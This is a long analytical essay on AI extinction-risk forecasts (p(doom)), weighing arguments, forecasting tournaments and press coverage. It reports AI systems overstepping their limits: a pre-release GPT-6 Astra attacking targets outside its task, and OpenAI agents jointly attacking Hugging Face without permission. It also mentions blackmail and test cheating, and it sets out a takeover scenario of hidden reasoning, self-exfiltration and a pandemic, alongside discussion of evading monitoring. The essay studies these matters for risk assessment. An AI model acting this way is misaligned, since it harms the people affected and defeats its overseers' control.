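In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra running without OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. In a simulated environment, the model successfully attacked targets outside its assigned task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web. The figure for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. The rise may reflect greater skill more than greater willingness to break the rules, because failed attacks weren't counted.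 OpenAI then shelved the planned public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

The blogger argues that if training produced dangerous aims by default, models would already be writing about takeover in their visible reasoning, since they aren't clever enough to hide it. Harms doubts this because thoughts of world domination don't help a model finish a training task, so training won't encourage them. He expects the first such thoughts to sound well-meant, such as a model reasoning that it should reach more people to help them. This is plausible, but it makes his view harder to test, because the absence of explicit takeover thoughts is then only weak evidence against it.

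### Whether it could defeat humanity

A superintelligence with harmful aims might still fail to defeat humanity. Bentham's Bulldog argues that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world, especially without a body. Harms replies that conquest has always required ambition, teamwork, money and labour as well as intelligence, and that an AI could have all of these. It could copy itself almost instantly, operate machines anywhere, earn money and pay people to work for it.

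The reviewer for The Argument, who disputes much of the book, accepts this part. She compares people trying to contain a superintelligence to small children scheming against their parents. Children's plans fail because they don't know which details, such as superglue on their hands, will give them away. She also doubts that people would carry out a good containment plan if they had one, since users already run AI-written code on their computers without checking it.

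Kraus is less sure. In the book's story of a takeover, an AI called Sable hides its reasoning, steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. He suggests ways people could make each step harder. Researchers could stop when a model begins to think in a language they can't follow, companies and laboratories could tighten security, and cheap language models could read everything a more powerful one writes. Even a superintelligence would need experiments to invent new weapons, and he thinks one only moderately cleverer than people might find this slow.

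These defences would probably help, but practice lags far behind them, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A more careful system would have gone unrecognised for longer.

Kraus points out that billions of capable agents might exist by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, and that many of them could side with people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side, so the AIs might cooperate with one another and exclude us. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for this, since hundreds of agents cooperated without permission. But they came from one company and were working on the same test, so the attack is only weak evidence that agents from rival companies would cooperate against people.

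The reviewer for Reason argues that complex systems would limit any intelligence, because nobody can predict an economy or an ecosystem far ahead and more computing power doesn't remove the uncertainty. This is a good argument that an AI would not be omnipotent, but it would not need to be omnipotent to kill everyone. Generals win wars without being able to forecast the weather, because they only have to plan better than the other side.

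The claim that a vastly superior system would win a conflict with people seems strong, and the doubts apply mainly to systems only somewhat better than people. It therefore matters a great deal how large an advantage the system gains and how quickly.

### How hard it is to kill every human

Winning a conflict is much easier than killing everyone. Michael Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation examined whether an AI could kill everyone and what that would involve, setting aside whether it would want to. They started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

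- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.
- **Disease** is more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone.
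- **Climate change** is an unlikely route to extinction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, which summarises the findings.

So the hypothesis held up for nuclear war but was in doubt for disease. An AI would still have to reach people who had isolated themselves. The full RAND report says this would require capable robots to be common, according to *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers. One piece of evidence suggests that today's models are not close to being able to kill everyone this way. Anthropic, the developer of Mythos 5, judged in its June 2026 system card that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

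The Observatory objects that the team looked at three familiar hazards, and that a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect weapons that nobody has thought of. This is possible, but it can't be checked, and someone could answer any argument by appealing to an unspecified weapon. The RAND analysis is useful mainly as evidence that it would be hard to kill everyone quickly with known methods.

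The Observatory's other objection is more damaging. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control this way could later kill people by any method, with no resistance and no deadline. The analysis therefore doesn't limit the chance of eventual extinction, but it does affect when extinction could happen, which matters because many forecasts have a date. If an AI took over in 2035 and let humanity die out over several centuries, that would count as no extinction in a forecast for 2100.

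### Death or only loss of control

Germany wanted the Netherlands' people alive and working, so the example shows how control can be gained with few resources, but not what an AI would do with it. The blogger's 2.6% covers both death and disempowerment, and critics of the book often accept the prediction of disempowerment but doubt the prediction of death. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for not compellingly explaining why people keep monkeys around when getting rid of them might serve human aims better.

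Collier lists the reasons for human survival that the book considers: people might be useful to an AI, trade with it, be replaced by a more useful variety of human, make good pets, or not be worth killing. She finds some of the book's answers good and others less convincing.

She also remarks that people have to work quite hard not to wipe out other animals by accident, which partly answers the monkey example. Monkeys survive because some people care about them and because people haven't yet needed all of their forests for industry, and many less lucky species have died out. People might likewise survive, reduced and powerless, if a superintelligence cared about them even slightly, but they would probably die if it didn't care at all and kept expanding.

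Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone therefore depends on its aims, as the question of control does. People would keep control of their future only if those aims were nearly right, but some people might survive as long as the aims weren't entirely wrong. Systems trained on human writing seem more likely to meet the standard for survival than the one for control, and the forecasters who expect disempowerment without extinction are probably assuming something like this.

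Harms suggests that an AI that disliked bloodshed could instead offer people pleasures better than sex and wait for them to die out, or persuade them to hand over the world. The AI would not have to hunt anyone down, so the logistical obstacles RAND describes would not apply. But this would take at least a century, and every isolated community would have to accept the offer.

Buck Shlegeris roughly agrees that extinction is 25% likely after an AI takeover, while Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain it would follow. These estimates differ by about a factor of four, and there is almost no evidence about which is closer to the truth. A forecast of extinction, unlike a forecast of disempowerment, has to include a guess at this probability.

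### Gradual or sudden progress

Collier thinks near-certainty of extinction depends on a sudden jump in ability, with one system going from below human level to far above it before anyone can respond. If progress is continuous, even if fast, she thinks people will have more than one try. She complains that the book gives the jump two sentences in its introduction and never explains why it should happen. Yudkowsky has replied that his argument doesn't need a sudden jump.

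His case is in the book's supplement, which a commenter quotes at length under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He argues that however smoothly abilities grow, at some point an AI becomes able to kill everyone, and developers must rely on what they learned before that point to keep people safe after it. The supplement compares this to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a good dictator by putting him in charge of a small town. The townspeople can still beat Bob up, so his good behaviour there shows little about how he would act with an army.

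An alignment researcher in the same discussion answers that there would be many Bobs, each somewhat more capable and more trusted than the last. At each step, developers would apply what they had learned from all the previous models to a slightly different one, rather than having to jump from a chatbot to a dictator. He finds it hard to believe that every Bob would hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. He expects many warnings, though people might miss them or explain them away.

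A simple calculation shows what each side gets right. Suppose developers have a 30% chance of finding and properly fixing a dangerous flaw in each generation of models. If there is one generation between the first signs of trouble and a system that could defeat humanity, the flaw has a 70% chance of surviving. That chance falls to 17% with five generations and 3% with ten, so gradual progress makes a very large difference. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that no test can reveal the flaw until a system is able to defeat humanity. The chance that the flaw survives ten generations is then about 22%, and adding more generations can't bring it below 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about flaws of this kind, which gradual progress doesn't help developers find in time.

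The researcher doubts that many flaws are of the hidden kind, because a model with such a flaw would have to care only about taking over and be willing to leave the takeover to a later model. Another participant points out that waiting would make sense if models considered a takeover by their successors as good as their own. But a model that expects to be replaced by one with different aims might try a plan that will probably fail, which would give people a warning.

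The time between steps matters as well as the number of steps. The philosopher Will MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40%. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he writes that once AI automates AI research, he expects about three to five years' worth of progress in one year, and that this relatively mild acceleration may explain much of his optimism. He gives a 10% to 20% chance to much larger accelerations. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months at today's pace, five years of progress in one year would mean a doubling about every 24 days. Progress would still be gradual in Collier's sense, but developers would have a little over three weeks to learn from each step.

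In a discussion of *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its argument, even a participant defending the text agrees that slow, gradual progress would give safety work a better chance. He adds that the work might still be too fast and sloppy to save anyone.

The extra time would be worth most if AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. They have a point about checking, since experts have argued for years about whose approach is right. But Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that produces useful ideas and behaves well enough not to kill anyone. Researchers could also test many partial results on existing models, even if they could not test a complete solution.

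The evidence so far favours gradual progress. Broad measures of AI ability have risen fairly steadily since 2024, and the misbehaviour of 2026 developed in visible stages. Single abilities can still jump, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did between spring and autumn. Expecting the steady rise to continue until AI is superhuman is a good reason, and the best one, to put the probability of extinction well below near-certainty. Forecasters who expect a discontinuity don't have that reason.

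### Observations that would move each side

Someone in the non-review discussion asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' minds. One answered that models should fail almost none of the safety tests that are within their abilities, and should not lie, delete a customer's code or encourage delusions. They would also be impressed if researchers fully understood GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards. Harms cites a prediction market that gave only a 21% chance of anyone fully interpreting GPT-2 by 2028. Another participant warned against treating a falling failure rate as success, because researchers can train away the symptoms their tests detect without removing the cause.

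The Security Institute's simulated attacks could provide useful evidence about both views. If later models matched Astra's skill but left out-of-scope targets alone in nearly every run, including when they had no sign that anyone was testing them, Yudkowsky and Soares's account of training would look weaker. If the 29% kept rising despite OpenAI's efforts to lower it, the blogger's 70% probability of acceptable aims by default would be hard to defend.

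The optimists' case would be weakened most if a model turned out to have concealed an aim while behaving well through several rounds of testing, or if a safety method worked on one generation of models and failed completely on the next. Either would show that hidden flaws are real, as would a large failure with no smaller ones before it. Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that the smallest event he would expect to make governments act might be an AI committing a murder or running a long-lived criminal enterprise. If that happened and companies carried on, his 60% estimate that people would shut AI down after a near miss should fall sharply. Harms thinks governments would more likely end civilian research and put heavy resources into their own projects, racing one another.

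The chance that a superintelligence could defeat humanity is easier to study than the chance that it would have that goal. Defenders could run exercises in which AI agents try to evade monitoring, acquire money or keep themselves running, and could record how often people catch them. If defenders kept succeeding against each new generation, that would support Kraus's view, at least for systems not much cleverer than people.

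## What the probabilities are worth as evidence

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure with p(doom), because anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. Nobody can do the same for an estimated 10% chance of extinction, which usually isn't calculated at all. Hinton himself describes such figures as gut feelings.

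A gut feeling can still be informative. Hubinger's "more than 10%" shows that someone who works on alignment every day takes extinction seriously. People disagree about whether it is also evidence of how likely extinction is.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks she learns very little from the forecasts. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as saying they are "all over the place because we are clueless". The newspaper cites nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200, and the 2022 superforecasters, who gave 0.38% for extinction by 2100. The outcomes and dates differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with her view that we are clueless, since she must have some reason for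 preferring their figure.

### The case against using them in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't act on these figures. They reposted the essay in autumn 2026, with "(still)" added before "too" in the title, because they thought p(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever and the new estimates were no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel.

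Narayanan and Kapoor judge these forecasts by a partly political standard. They think a government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing their models openly, should give those people a reason they could accept. A forecaster could supply one by pointing to similar past cases, a tested theory or her own record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three are missing for extinction from AI.

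Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. Political events are harder to classify. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared its situation to failed negotiations, countries leaving treaties or forced currency changes. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

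Theory can sometimes support a probability for something that has never happened, such as an asteroid wiping out humanity. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how impacts become rarer as they get larger, and can calculate roughly how large one must be to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is nothing comparable for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability into four components, but it sets their values to reproduce totals that experts had already given, so the components aren't evidence for the totals.

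The choice of method can also affect an estimate more than the evidence does. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forum writer explains that an earlier method of adjusting the estimate had understated the risk by more than a factor of ten. Most of the increase came from correcting that method, and new evidence raised the figure only modestly.

### Whether a good record would show

That leaves the forecaster's record as possible evidence. Success in predicting elections is no reason to believe a forecaster who says aliens will land next year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it would be hard to tell from even a long record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

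They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the exact probability of an event. The other does too, except that she never says less than 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the second forecaster would score worse under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take around a trillion.

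These numbers are for two forecasters who answer different questions, about events of every likelihood, so luck hides the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If those questions were also all about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. That would be a very large tournament, but a possible one. It would show who exaggerates the chance of coups and dam failures, but not whether the same people can judge extinction, which is the stronger part of the objection.

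Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters overestimate the risk. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Both biases are plausible, but their argument about scoring is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. But if she finds one in a million and 2% equally plausible, her best answer is the average, about 1%. That is her actual probability once she allows for her own uncertainty, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

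Officials may also misread the figures. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. So they too have some idea of which probabilities would be worrying.

### Deciding without a reliable number

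Governments have to make a decision anyway, and leaving AI companies alone also depends on a view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would increase the risk. One reader of their essay objected that they can't be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also help if it is high.

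In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. If mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This calculation doesn't need a p(doom), but it does need a guess at how much the work would change it, which is no easier to make. The level of risk also limits the guess, since for someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%, a cut of 0.1 points would remove more than a quarter of the danger.

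A rough calculation shows when the uncertainty matters. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is, and count only the people alive today:

| Probability of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 83 million |
| 3% | 25 million |
| 0.38% | 3 million |
| One in a million | 830 |

Anyone who accepts one of the first three rows has reason to support quite expensive policies. A reader of Hanania's post on which experts to trust similarly argued that 2% and 17% call for much the same response. Only someone who accepts the last row could reasonably treat the subject as minor. So the dispute over reliability matters most for very small probabilities, where it is also hardest to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

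The table leaves out everyone who might live in the future. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that including them can make the loss so large that even an absurdly small probability outweighs every other concern, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God. This is a good reason not to base policy only on multiplying the probability by the loss. But their argument doesn't justify treating the risk as low, since it undermines low estimates as much as high ones.

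### How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

Some evidence about the forecasters themselves now exists. By the summer of 2025, FRI knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, counting each date separately, that it had asked in its 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that occurred:

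| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the olympiad result in 2035, ten years later than it came.

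The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on whether language models would improve faster than people expected, so 3 to 1 is probably fairer. A reader who had trusted both groups equally, and averaged their median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, would have got 1.7%. Weighting the experts 3 to 1 raises this to 2.3%, and relying on the experts alone raises it only to 3%. The superforecasters' errors are a good reason to distrust their timing, but they don't justify a forecast of 25%.

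Sceptics about fast change did better on climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

In both groups, the typical member did not beat two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. The rules conflict on extinction. Assuming no change implies that humanity will survive, as it has every year so far, while extending the trend in AI abilities leads to systems more capable than people.

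FRI also tested whether accurate short-range forecasters hold different views about 2100. It split participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent difference in their estimates of long-range risks, with correlations close to zero. This is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, because the participants were so similar in accuracy that any effect would be hard to detect. But preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their record assumes that short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions, and FRI hasn't found evidence that it does.

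The Forecasting Research Institute also reported that the tournament participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. They may have understood the arguments better, or their own views may have been closer to the typical one, which makes others easier to predict. Participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too, so each figure probably reflects, in part, how dangerous that person finds the world in general.

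### Percentages and odds

When FRI asked the public for odds instead of percentages, the median estimate of extinction fell about a million-fold, to about one in 20 million. That is about 6,000 times lower than the base rate of 0.03% per century, so asking for odds may make people's estimates too low, even if asking for percentages makes them too high.

One explanation is that people associate the two formats with different kinds of events. They hear percentages used for elections, where the chances usually lie between 5% and 95%, and odds used for lotteries. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely then picks a number that sounds small in the format she is using. A commenter on FRI's announcement pointed out that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and one in a thousand like a high one, although they are equal.

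Another commenter thought the examples of very unlikely events that FRI gave people answering in odds may have lowered their answers more than the format did, and suggested swapping the two groups' examples. People answering in percentages would see the 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and people answering in odds would see the one-in-six chance of rolling a five. If the examples matter more than the format, the people using percentages should then give the lower answers.

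Nobody has shown how large the effect is for experts or superforecasters. FRI's employee expected it to be smaller for them, but the first commenter replied that it could still be huge. In the commenter's hypothetical example, the superforecasters' answers fall by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. Their medians for extinction from AI would then be about 0.0004% and 0.0003%, and the disagreement that FRI spent months trying to explain would almost disappear. FRI could measure the real factors cheaply by giving each format to half of its panel.

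### Who is asked

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to learn why their p(doom) estimates run from about zero to 99%. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the central ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Field found two camps, one that gives a low p(doom) and sees AI as a tool people can control, and another that sees it as an agent they can't control.

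Learning the arguments might make experts worry, or experts who already worry might seek out the arguments. Field's survey can't separate these explanations, because it asked each person only once.

The Harvard study is a little more useful here because participants answered twice. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the argument of his book, followed by a longer conversation in which Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. The mean estimate of the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered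 theirs.

So hearing the arguments can raise people's estimates, at least just after a talk and among newcomers. But before the talk, unlike among Field's experts, people who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't, probably because the audience was self-selected. The answer choices may also have raised the mean, since the lowest, "under 5%", was counted as 2.5% even for someone who thought the risk was one in a million.

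Kauk got a median of 10% from 241 language models in November 2026, but as evidence their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241. He suspects that the models repeat published estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, which supports this. Newer models gave figures that were closer together but no higher, which fits the idea that developers train them on much the same text.

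More expensive models gave higher estimates, with a typical model's figure rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Price is only a rough guide to ability, so this doesn't show that more capable models give higher estimates. The answers also varied when Kauk repeated the question to the same model, and he had to average five runs to get stable figures. As a better test, he suggests training models without the published estimates and checking whether they still give the same answer. Until someone does this, people who ask a chatbot about the risk may wrongly conclude that experts agree on it.

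### Whether the near-certain forecast can be tested

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they reply to critics who have told them that the company will destroy the world, and argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of extinction can't be tested. They have a commercial interest in the question, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest.

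Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes predictions about superintelligence but almost none about existing systems. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a model's bad behavior to alien drives and its good behavior to developers training it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone, an idea nobody should take seriously without specific evidence. They also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easily developers would make today's models friendly, and later said their theory had always allowed for it.

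Yudkowsky and Soares cite real cases, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and Grok's antisemitism. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things, so the cases fit human drives better than alien ones. S.K., who replied to the essay point by point on LessWrong, gives a stranger example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote obsessively about spirals and got users to post messages about them online. This looks alien, but it is very different from wanting to take over the world.

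S.K. also explains that nobody has caught a model attempting a takeover because no current model could survive without people, so an attempt would gain it nothing. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it means that the absence of such attempts is not evidence either way, so the charge is partly right.

A commenter under a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to the demand for empirical evidence alone. People do rely on reasoning about things they haven't tried. An engineer, for example, can reject a bridge design without building it by using mechanics that others have tested many times. But nobody has a tested theory of which aims a training method produces.

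Optimists face a similar problem, because their forecast that people will keep control of systems much more capable than themselves also fits everything seen so far. Barnett and colleagues did make one testable claim, that companies make models more controllable by finding and fixing problems in each version. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests, which counts somewhat against this claim, but OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model, as its process is supposed to do.

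Bayes' rule shows what follows from a theory that fits everything:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the theory is true) / P(evidence if its rival is true)

Suppose the probability that today's models would be mostly friendly was 90% under Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and 95% under the optimists' theory. Seeing these models would then multiply the odds of extinction by only about 0.95, so someone who is 95% sure of extinction now must have been about 95% sure before seeing them. That confidence comes almost entirely from the argument in the book. The argument might still be right, but a reader can't use the behaviour of current systems to check whether 95% is a better estimate than 30%.

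### What would make the forecasts checkable

Harford points out that forecasts of extinction can't be checked in the usual way, by setting a deadline and waiting. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to credit the forecaster. If the deadline passes safely, that is only weak evidence against her. Survival favors a forecast near zero over one of 50% by only about 2 to 1, and over one of 10% by about 1.1 to 1.

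Forecasts of smaller losses don't have this problem. Harford describes AI Risks Outlook, a forecasting project about losses that people could observe and count. It is run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research on accurate forecasters led to the term "superforecaster". Nikola Jurkovic's forecast about the holidays at the end of 2027 is also easier to check than his figure for 2030, since most of the disruptions he has in mind would leave many people alive to check it.

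Forecasters could also say in advance what would change their minds. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might give a 20% chance that by 2030 an independent evaluator finds an AI that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. She might add that her forecast would be 30% if this happens and 5% if it doesn't. The numbers have to fit together, and here they do:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

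In 2030 anyone could score the forecaster's 20% prediction and check whether she had moved her original 10% estimate to 30% or 5%, as she had promised. If she had done neither, the 10% would look less like a considered judgement.

Comparing forecasts under different policies would also help governments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which is about the arrival of AGI, notes that an official can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether any particular action would change it. RAND's researchers recommend asking how a forecast would differ under different policies. For AI, the baseline for that comparison needs to be chosen carefully. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that we can easily imagine doing nothing about asteroids, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions.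 A forecaster would have to say how much of that work she assumes.

The signposts also have to measure something that matters. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it mattered little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Questions about jobs, military spending or the work that AI does unsupervised would be harder to settle but more useful.

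The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

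## How the public, the press and politicians received the warnings

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on the initial training of language models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Several more senior people had left AI companies with similar warnings since 2023, but none of their resignation posts had drawn a comparable audience.

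### What Coxon wrote

Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". International Business Times quotes him as expecting systems that "can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" and acquire real power. He denied that the fear inside the companies was a marketing stunt, and said that executives play it down to the press. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build superintelligence first.

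According to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon ended the thread more hopefully, saying he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination". He called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot that might make American companies more willing to sign agreements on the pace of development. He thought preventing a global race might require costly steps, such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

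In Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with everyone's lives would probably not raise its value.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he worried about the future because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His posts are therefore mostly testimony about his colleagues' beliefs, which he was in a good position to know, and don't add evidence that those beliefs are right.

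### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios interviewed him the next day. It had over 150 million on 10 September, according to Fortune reporter Forlini in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, and 169 million by 13 September, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

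Jan Leike's May 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post about resigning from Anthropic drew about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. But in the line he quotes, Leike complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is much less alarming than a claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

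Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was timing. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and most people were simply astonished by AI. By September 2026 many Americans resented AI companies for building data centres near their homes, which they feared would raise their electricity bills. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and by September at least 71% opposed having one in their area. Forlini also credits the Hugging Face attack, which gave people a concrete example of AI acting without permission, and how quickly Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon.

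All of these probably helped, but there are too few earlier resignations to say how much each one mattered. Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is more likely to be right than Hinton was in 2023.

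### How Anthropic answered

Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added his forecast of more than 10%. Samuel Marks also publicly agreed, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Anthropic declined to comment to International Business Times, and it answered CNN by pointing to Hubinger's follow-up post, in which he rated the risk from current models as low. In its August safety assessment, Anthropic had also called the risk low but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

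Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and on 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on the industry to slow down. paddo concludes that Coxon and Amodei never disagreed about the facts. That seems right, since both think AI could kill everyone and they differ over whether Anthropic should keep building it. But agreement inside one company is weaker evidence of that danger than it looks, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so the company probably attracts people who already worry about extinction, and its staff have mostly seen the same evidence.

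### What the retellings changed

Many readers met Hubinger's forecast through news reports, some of which changed it.

- Scripps News carried a CNN text according to which Hubinger believes the chance is "under 10% over the next decade". He had written ">10%", so someone probably misread the sign. A reader of this version could think that he agrees with the superforecasters' 0.38%, which his actual post rules out.
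- CBS News quoted the forecast correctly but left out his follow-up about present models. Readers could easily have assumed that he was afraid of the chatbots they were using.
- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, included the low present risk, but wrote "10%" instead of "more than 10%" and added the words "without proper safeguards". Hubinger stated no such condition. If the 10% applied only to a world without safeguards, his overall forecast would be lower.

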